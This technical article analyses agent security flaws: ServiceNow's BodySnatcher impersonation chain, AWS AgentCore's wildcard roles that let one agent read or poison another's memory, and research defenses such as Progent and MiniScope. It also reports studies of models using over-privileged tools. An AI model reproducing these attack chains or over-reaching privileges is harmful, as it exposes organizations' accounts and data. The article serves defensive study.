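ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use for internal requests, such as ordering hardware or filing support tickets. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, handles requests through topics, which are workflows that developers define in advance. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw CVE-2025-12420, which he named BodySnatcher. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* explains that employees can use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so the platform needs another way to identify them.

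Messages from these outside services arrive at one endpoint, the Virtual Agent API. ServiceNow keeps a record for each service, called a provider, with the rules for checking its messages. The providers involved in this flaw worked in two steps:

1. The outside service presents a fixed secret to prove that it sent the message.
2. ServiceNow matches the person who wrote the message to a ServiceNow account and runs the conversation with that account's permissions. This step is account linking.

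The second step depends on the first. The email address in a message is reasonable evidence of who wrote it if Slack has logged that person in and ServiceNow has verified that the message came from Slack. But anyone who can pose as Slack can enter any email address.

### A secret common to every customer

The Now Assist AI Agents application added providers that let AI agents outside ServiceNow work with those inside it. These providers used the same unchanging secret at every customer, whereas even OpenClaw's shared token differs between gateways. Anyone who learned the secret could use it at any customer where the providers were active.

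A sender with the secret still had to be linked to an account, and the providers did this by email address, without requiring a password or a second factor such as a code from the user's phone. An outsider with the secret could supply an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow would treat the rest of the conversation as the administrator's. The attacker never went through the company's ordinary login page, so any protection there made no difference.

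AppOmni thinks these two faults would have done little harm by themselves. An attacker could have sent IT support a request in an administrator's name, but ServiceNow sent replies to a preset address that the attacker didn't control. AI agents made the false identity much more useful to an attacker.

### From a false identity to a new administrator

ServiceNow had built a separate API for outside agents, which required callers to have a ServiceNow account. This API converted each request into the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue. Costello found that a caller could send a request in that format straight to the Virtual Agent API, which didn't require an account, and start the same topic for running agents. As with OpenClaw's session resets, the stricter check protected only one route to the function.

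An agent could run as long as it was active and the user had permission to run it. Customers generally believed that, outside testing, someone also had to deploy it first to a channel with the Now Assist feature turned on.

ServiceNow included an example agent with the application, so every customer that installed the application had it. The agent could create records in any table, including the tables that list users and their roles. In Costello's demonstration, it created a new user and made that user an administrator. Costello then reset the account's password and logged in normally, gaining lasting access from one conversation under a false identity.

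The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked the person in the conversation, who was the attacker. Costello could approve the change without seeing the question. A confirmation step can catch a model's mistake, but it can catch an impostor only if the request reaches the real user outside that conversation.

### Dates, versions and the fix

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later, on 30 October. The public advisory followed on 12 January 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026). The flaw affected two components:

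| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The list of affected versions comes from AppOmni. ServiceNow's own entry in the CVE database, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives 5.0.26 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, but both sources list the same fixed versions.

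AppOmni tells customers on ServiceNow's own cloud that they don't need to do anything, but ServiceNow's advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, reported updating only "the majority of hosted instances" on 30 October. The CVE entry mentions separate updates for hosted customers with unique configurations, so those customers should check their version numbers. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix.

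According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replaced the providers' secrets and removed the example agent. ServiceNow's CVE entry mentions security updates without describing them, so it isn't clear whether the new versions also changed how these providers link accounts. If they didn't, an outsider who obtained a leaked new secret would again need only a user's email address to get into that user's account. AppOmni therefore recommends requiring a second factor for account linking, which would have stopped the attack before any agent ran. The setting for this works only if the provider's linking script also carries out the check.

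ServiceNow rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges. That classification fits the example agent well, but authentication failed first, and repairing it was more important than removing the agent. If ServiceNow had removed only the agent, an outsider could still have impersonated users and run any agent those users could run. If it had repaired only the account linking, the agent would still have had more power than it needed, but only callers who really had permission could have used it.

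Retiring unused agents also helps, since Costello's attack could exploit an active agent even if nobody used it. A ServiceNow administration tool flags active agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

CyberScoop also describes a problem AppOmni found on the platform that didn't involve impersonation. A user with few privileges wrote instructions in a data field, and a more privileged user's agent later read them. That agent could then recruit stronger agents and change records, because the default settings grouped agents into teams and let them find one another. ServiceNow confirmed that it had designed the platform to behave this way and clarified its documentation. Better authentication wouldn't help, because the agent really was working for the privileged user. The problem was how much the agent could access, as it was on Amazon's platform.

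### Roles and wildcards on AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running AI agents. An agent's program runs in a part of the service called the runtime. A separate part, called memory, stores the agent's conversations, and tools called code interpreters run code that the agent writes. A registry holds each agent's container image, which packages its code and files.

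A program on AWS acts through a role, which is an identity with a set of permissions. AWS gives the program temporary credentials for that role. Each permission specifies an action and the resources it covers. An asterisk in a resource name is a wildcard that matches anything, so permission to read `memory/*` covers every memory in the account, including any created later.

AWS published a starter toolkit that sets up an agent with a few commands and creates a role for it if the developer doesn't choose one. In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines the role the toolkit created. The team found wildcards in the role's permissions for memory, code interpreters, container images and the runtimes of other agents, and called the result "Agent God Mode".

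Suppose the company runs a calendar agent and a payroll agent in one AWS account. In simplified form, the toolkit's role gives the calendar agent the permissions on the left, while those on the right would be enough:

```text
WILDCARD ROLE                     CALENDAR AGENT'S ROLE

allow read, write                 allow read, write
   on memory/*                       on memory/calendar
allow run_code                    allow run_code
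   on interpreter/*                  on interpreter/calendar
allow download                    allow download
   on image/*                        on image/calendar
allow invoke                      (no permission to
   on runtime/*                      invoke other agents)
```

AWS denies anything that no policy allows, so the limited role has no access to payroll's memory. An operator can narrow the role's access further with policies that restrict memory by session, namespace (a division of the stored records) and actor (the person or agent to whom a conversation belongs). If the calendar agent never needs to run code, its role should not include the interpreter permission either.

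### What one agent could reach

With the wildcard role, someone who took over the calendar agent could read or alter the payroll agent's stored conversations if they had the identifier of payroll's memory. Like an OpenClaw session key, this identifier does not prove that its holder has permission. Obtaining it was the only obstacle to using the memory wildcard, and the image wildcard removed that obstacle. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another agent's container image and found the memory identifier in a file inside. The image wildcard also exposed the other agent's source code, as well as images unrelated to agents.

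Code interpreters carry a less obvious risk because each can have its own role. If the calendar agent runs code in payroll's interpreter, the code runs with the interpreter's permissions rather than the calendar agent's, which makes the interpreter a confused deputy. An attacker who controls the calendar agent gains only if some interpreter in the account has permissions the agent lacks. A role limited to the calendar interpreter has the same weakness on a smaller scale, so the operator should check what that interpreter's own role permits.

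The last wildcard let one agent start any other and give it instructions. An attacker who couldn't read the payroll database directly could instruct the payroll agent to read it.

Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, tested all four permissions in an AWS account with one attacking agent and one victim. The attack took less than a minute. A single request returned the victim's conversation history, which included API credentials and revenue figures. The attacker could also plant instructions in that history for the victim to follow in later sessions. Torkura's company, Mitigant, sells the software that ran the test, but the result is what one would expect from the permissions.

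The test also showed that a customer might notice little, because by default AWS's audit log records changes to AgentCore resources but not reads and writes of stored memory. A customer can turn on logging for those reads and writes, but Torkura found that AWS hides the contents of each write. The customer can then prove that one agent wrote to another's memory, but can't see from the log what it wrote.

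All of these attacks begin with control of one agent, so the role determined how far an intruder could go from there but did not provide the initial access.

### Why isolating each session did not contain the role

AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate CPU, memory and files, and destroys it when the session ends. Code in one session therefore can't read another session's files. This isolation didn't protect stored conversations, which are kept outside the microVM so that an agent can remember people between sessions.

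A request for payroll's memory goes through these steps:

1. Code in the calendar agent's microVM asks a local metadata service for the role's credentials and receives them.
2. The code sends the memory service a request signed with those credentials.
3. AWS checks whether the role may read payroll's memory.
4. The role covers `memory/*`, so the memory service returns the conversations.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the microVM can get the role's credentials. That includes code that a model wrote after reading a prompt injection. A stronger barrier around the microVM wouldn't prevent this, because the code never leaves it. Separate OpenClaw gateways contain a leak better because they divide the credentials and stored data as well as the running programs. On AWS, separate accounts for payroll and the rest of the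 company would have a similar effect, since a role can't access another account unless that account allows it.

Even a role limited to one agent covers everyone who uses that agent. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* advises that the role should have no more privileges than the people or programs that can start the agent. If E is the set of permissions in the agent's role and P₁ to Pₙ are those of its n callers, this means

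E ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

An agent that serves both an intern and the finance director can then do only what both of them are allowed to do. That is safe, but the director will probably find the agent useless for finance.

To give callers different access, the agent needs different credentials for different requests. AWS explains in its security blog that an operator can't narrow the runtime's role for a single invocation. Instead, the agent's program can request temporary credentials with a session policy attached. These credentials grant only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, much like OpenClaw's intersection of scopes.

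The session policy works if the model only picks tools and trusted code makes the requests. It is weaker against hostile code in the microVM because, as with OpenClaw's scope header, the caller supplies the limit. Hostile code can use the runtime's original credentials or, in many setups, request new ones without the session policy, so the original role must also be narrow. A permission boundary, which a security team attaches to a role to cap its permissions, is more reliable because the agent can't leave it out.

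AgentCore doesn't track which user owns which session, so the customer's own software has to. If that software sends one user's request with another user's session identifier, the request will reach the other user's session despite the microVM isolation.

### Amazon's response and later changes

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025 and received AWS's clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS didn't dispute the findings. It acknowledged in a statement that the toolkit's roles don't follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing.

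There is a case for that response, since customers are responsible for their own roles under AWS's terms and a quick-start tool that fails on the first missing permission defeats its purpose. But the toolkit created the agent's memory and image repository itself, so it could have filled in their names. In Unit 42's example the memory's identifier began with the agent's name, and AWS's *Runtime Permissions* recommends a production policy that limits image access to a repository named after the agent. The toolkit could have generated much of that policy without asking the developer anything. A warning in the documentation also doesn't help someone who has already tried the toolkit and put the result into service.

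AWS has since directed new projects to the AgentCore CLI. AWS's *Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit* describes the old toolkit as "no longer the recommended starting point", although it remains available. In June 2026, Torkura reported that the old toolkit still created the wildcard role. The CLI hasn't ended the problem of broad defaults, since AWS also warns against using the CLI's generated policies in production.

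The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* is much narrower than the one Unit 42 found. It does not let an agent access stored memory or code interpreters, or start other agents. But it still lets an agent download every container image in the account's region, which is how Unit 42 found the memory identifier.

By March 2026 AWS had also made it possible to attach a policy to a memory itself, as Jinno, in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*, noticed. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sets out how this policy combines with the agent's role:

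| Agent's role | Memory's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allows access | No matching rule | Allowed |
| Allows access | Denies access | Denied |
| No matching rule | Allows access | Allowed |
| No matching rule | No matching rule | Denied |

The first row is easy to get wrong. A policy that allows the payroll agent to use payroll's memory doesn't stop the calendar agent from reading it through the wildcard role, so the policy also has to explicitly deny every other role. Code interpreters don't support these policies, so the agent's role has to restrict access to them.

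On 28 August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced a further control that ties memory access to the person or program that signed in. A gateway in front of the memory can require the actor in a request to match the identity in the caller's verified token. This check stops one employee from reading another's conversations by changing an identifier when both use the same agent.

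According to AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory*, the gateway can't apply the rules to batch operations, and its log-only mode records violations without blocking them. The gateway does the checking, so an agent whose role allows direct access to memory could presumably bypass it. An agent therefore still needs a narrow role when the new control is in use.

### A false caller and an over-privileged one

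The two platforms failed at different checks:

| | ServiceNow | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed first | The common secret and an email address | Control of one agent |
| Who the platform took the caller to be | Another user | The agent, correctly |
| Missing check | Whether the sender was the account's owner | Whether the memory or tool was one the agent needed |
| Vendor's response | New secrets, and removal of the example agent | A warning, and later a different setup tool |

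Neither repair would have worked on the other platform. Stronger authentication on AgentCore would have verified the calendar agent's identity, but AWS would still have given it payroll's records. Narrower roles at ServiceNow would have limited what an attacker could do as some users, but the attacker could still have impersonated an administrator, whose role has to be broad.

The cases also call for different investigations. In the ServiceNow case, requests ran under the impersonated user's account, so an investigator might begin by questioning an innocent employee. In the AWS case, the log would identify the right agent if the customer had turned on the necessary logging, but the requests would look legitimate because the role allowed them.

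AgentCore can also accept an unverified identity, as ServiceNow did. An agent that needs to use outside services for a person can request a token for that person in two ways. AWS either verifies a signed token from the company's login system or accepts whatever user identifier the caller supplies, which proves no more than an email address does. AWS recommends the first method for production and advises customers to deny the second wherever they don't need it. Its sample role allows both, so a company that copies the sample should remove the permission for the second.

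## Research systems that restrict agents' tool permissions

An employee who is allowed to use the company's calendar agent can set off a harmful tool call if the model misreads the request or follows an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation. The gateway allows the call because the employee is authenticated and authorized to use the tool. Invariant Labs' attack on a GitHub agent succeeded in the same way. Researchers have therefore built systems that restrict an agent to what its current task needs, a limit that a caller's scopes can't express.

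Models also use more privilege than they need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three of which had more privilege than necessary. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used one of those three in fewer than 10% of tasks, while Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%.

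Models chose high-privilege tools more often in tests where the lower-privilege tools failed temporarily, for example with a dropped connection. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but in 35 others it moved to one after trying two of the three lower-privilege tools. Instructions to prefer low privilege helped less once tools began to fail. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce high-privilege tool use, and one small model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after such training. Newer models may choose better, but operators can't rely on that, because a dropped connection can change a model's choice.

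### Progent: rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a check between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, alice. In Progent's notation, the rule for posting it is roughly:

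```text
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" },
   fallback return "The tool call is not allowed"
```

Suppose an agent is summarizing recent emails, and one of them contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email, and it returns an error so that the agent can continue with the summary. Progent makes this decision without using a language model. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that matches neither.

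A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the tool's result. If it might, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

The result could contain an injection, so Progent tests the proposal before using it. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks whether

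A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies a proposed change that only narrows the policy, but a change that would allow any new call needs approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, but restricting its recipient to alice doesn't. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, because the set of allowed calls can't grow between approvals.

Progent was tested mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and on a second benchmark, ASB. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the agent and wrote the policies.

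| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all expansions approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy kept throughout | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the policies | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB, all expansions approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. With a simpler defense that removes irrelevant tools before the task starts, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, because that defense does not check tool-call arguments.

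The 1.0% result mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies, because approval was automatic and the solver blocked nothing. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, which makes the low figure more impressive. The 0% result assumes a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients.

In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues do not report how much delay Progent adds, but it makes an extra model call before the task, another after each tool call and a further one whenever it drafts a policy update.

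### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses OAuth scopes, which services such as Gmail already define, instead of having a model write the policy. It lists the methods that each scope authorizes and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope below another if the second authorizes all the same methods and more. Scope names don't reliably show this order. In Outlook, for example, Mail.Read sounds like a subset of Mail.ReadWrite but isn't.

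In MiniScope, the agent first submits a plan of its tool calls. A solver finds a minimal set of scopes that covers the plan, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any the agent doesn't yet have. The user can grant them for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. It checks every call against that token's permissions before forwarding the call to the service.

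Let x_v be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of methods that v authorizes. The solver minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x_v

while making sure that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. Suppose a calendar service has these scopes:

| Scope | Methods it authorizes |
|---|---|
| details.read | 3 |
| events.read | 6 |
| calendar.read | 8, including all those in the other two |

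For a task that reads only the calendar's details, the solver selects details.read, which authorizes three methods. If the task also reads an event, the method counts of the two narrow scopes add up to nine, while calendar.read authorizes eight, so the solver selects calendar.read. But the narrow scopes must overlap, because calendar.read's eight methods include all of theirs. If they share two methods, they authorize only seven in total, and the solver has selected the larger grant because its formula counts shared methods twice.

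Such overlaps are likely, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods accept permissions from more than one branch of the hierarchy. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another formula for scoring permissions, and one that counted each method once would avoid the problem. Even then, two equally small sets might each include a permission that the other lacks. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best set is unique.

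In the MiniScope paper's example of an attack, a user asks an agent to reply to the latest email, and MiniScope requests read-only access to Gmail. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full access, and the user refuses. This prevents the deletion, but the agent also never sends the reply. A less attentive user might have agreed, since replying also requires more than read-only access. The solver finds the least privilege for the plan, but the attacker has changed the plan, so stopping the attack depends on the user noticing it.

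Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and compared MiniScope with language models that chose the scopes themselves. They didn't measure attack success or task completion. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. MiniScope's own answer was the standard of correctness, so these rates can't show whether any model chose better scopes than MiniScope. The number of methods authorized is more informative. On tasks that used several applications, GPT-5's choices authorized 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's authorized 2.19 times as many.

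MiniScope also added little delay. Tasks across several applications took 5.23 seconds on average, compared with 4.91 without any protection and 20.5 when GPT-5 chose the scopes. The burden on users is harder to judge. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

The solver also found excess permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when it needed only 32. The extra permissions let it change and delete email, although its interface advertised only reading. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors. The companies may have corrected them since.

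### How much unneeded privilege remains

An attack success rate counts only the calls a model makes, so a defense that would have allowed a harmful call still gets a perfect score if the model ignores the injection. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests which unneeded calls a defense would allow, whether or not a model makes them. It uses 10,471 tests built from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Each test gives the defense one proposed call at a particular point in a task.

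Let w(c) be the weight of an unneeded call c. It ranges from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The privilege left open is

leakage = (sum of w(c) over the unneeded calls allowed) / (sum of w(c) over all unneeded calls)

A defense that allows everything scores 1. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making or guiding the decisions, along with two reference policies that Sharma and colleagues wrote from the correct solutions:

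| Defense or reference policy | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: correct tool names, any arguments | 0.355 | 100% | Not measured |
| Claude Code's Auto mode, where a model judges each call | 0.301 | Not measured | −3.4 |
| AC4A, where a model writes one policy per task | 0.111 | 72% | −35.1 |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90% | 0.0 |
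| CaMeL, which tracks where data came from | 0.090 | 70% | −21.6 |
| Permission Assistant, where a model predicts the user's decision | 0.081 | 96% | −11.3 |
| Reference: correct tool names and arguments | 0.002 | 91% | Not measured |

Filtering tools by name alone, as OpenClaw's tool policy does, leaves about a third of the weighted privilege open even when someone has chosen exactly the right tools. Progent leaves much less open without reducing task completion, but it still leaves about fifty times as much open as the policy that specifies exact arguments.

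In one task, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the agent has to change a standing payment to 1,200. Progent allowed that change, but it would also have allowed 0, 0.01 or 12,000. The model that wrote the first policy presumably left the amount open because the new rent appears only in the notice, which the agent hadn't yet read. Progent's policy updates help, since its leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161 without them.

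Progent would have allowed every call the attacker needed in 34 of 609 attacks (5.6%). In Shi and colleagues' test, 1.0% of attacks succeeded. The two tests used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the gap is probably due to attacks that Progent would not have stopped but the agent ignored.

AC4A, Progent, CaMeL and Permission Assistant, in the middle of the table, are too close to rank because their confidence intervals all overlap. AgentDojo's own tests also confirm only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote. The systems differ much more in completed tasks, which is a good reason to prefer Progent to AC4A.

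### Where task limits fail

A policy written by a model can be wrong from the start. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because an injection in a tool's result could lead an update to relax the rules. The solver in Progent's current version addresses this if someone reviews the expansions. It does not correct an initial policy that is too broad, and the agent keeps any excess permissions unless a later update removes them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce such a policy. On ASB, most successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

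Tasks that change midway are harder still. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan as it learns more, which probably helps explain why so few of Progent's updates needed approval. *AgentDyn*'s own 60 tasks all require replanning, with an average of 33 tools available, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Progent completed far fewer of these tasks, which the paper attributes to how hard it is to write accurate rules for so many tools.

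Progent may be more capable than that result suggests. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) also tested Progent on AgentDyn and reports that the released adapter turns policy updates off by default. If Li and colleagues used the same default, they tested Progent without the feature designed for changing tasks. With updates on, a person would have to review many more expansions, or the operator would have to approve them automatically and give up the guarantee.

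Permissions that an agent gains partway through a task also need to end. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file for one step, and argues that the agent should lose access to the file after that step. Progent can narrow a policy at that point, but only if the model proposes the change. MiniScope discards a session's permissions when the session ends, which could be long after the agent last needed them.

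Neither system deals well with calls that are harmless alone but do damage in combination. A Progent rule can refer only to the arguments of the current call. If a task requires an agent to read a private repository and write to a public one, separate rules for the two calls can't keep the private text out of the public repository. MiniScope is coarser and is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the granted scopes, such as calling the same tool with different arguments, so it would not stop an agent with permission to change payments from changing the wrong one.

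CaMeL addresses combinations of permissions by tracking where each value came from and who may receive it, but in the Ajar tests with Sonnet 5 it also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by about a quarter. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes adding a list of forbidden combinations to the limits set by a person's role and the current task. Such a list would be easier to enforce, but someone has to think of each combination in advance. Splitting the work between agents doesn't remove the problem, because permissions held by several agents can also combine (*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, 2026).

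Most of the evidence also comes from attacks written before the defense existed. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note that attackers who adapted to twelve earlier defenses beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported almost no successful attacks. Those defenses tried to make models recognize or resist injections, so Progent's fixed checks may hold up better. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the policy updates, with every expansion approved, and the success rate rose only slightly. In Narisetty and colleagues' independent test on a small model, ordinary attacks succeeded against Progent 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, so a determined attacker might do better.

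### Combining task limits with caller limits

Let C be the set of tool calls that the caller's scopes and role permit, and T the set that the task's policy permits. An agent should make only the calls in

C ∩ T

Progent assumes that the user's request is honest. A thief with a stolen credential writes the request, and the model writes a policy to match, so only C limits the damage. If an honest employee's agent reads an injected instruction, the employee's scopes may well cover the harmful call, in which case only T can block it.

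*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reports that the agent frameworks it audited control which tools are available but by default don't authorize each call. AWS recommends an independent authorization check at the tool or its interface, and warns that a call sent without the user's identity runs with the agent's permissions. The service then can't limit the call to what the user is allowed to do.

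Progent also accepts fixed policies that people write to cover every task, which seem a natural place to put the caller's limits. It applies the fixed policy first, then sends any call that matches none of the fixed rules to the task's policy. Under this algorithm, the task's policy can allow any call that the fixed rules don't cover, although Shi and colleagues state that the combination can't allow more than the fixed policy does. The task's policy also can't narrow a fixed allow rule, because Progent doesn't check it for calls that the fixed rule already allows. An operator who wants a fixed policy to limit what the task's policy can allow must therefore write it with forbid rules.

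The company's scheduler needs something simpler. It calls the calendar tool directly, so there is no request in ordinary language from which a model could write a policy. One fixed rule would be enough:

```text
allow list_events when { calendar == "company" }
```

OpenClaw's allow list already restricts the scheduler's agent to the calendar tool. A Progent rule would also limit which calendar the agent can read, and Progent would block every other call because no task policy would allow it. The check would have to sit in front of the calendar server, because a check inside the agent's own program would miss a call that goes straight to the gateway's endpoint.
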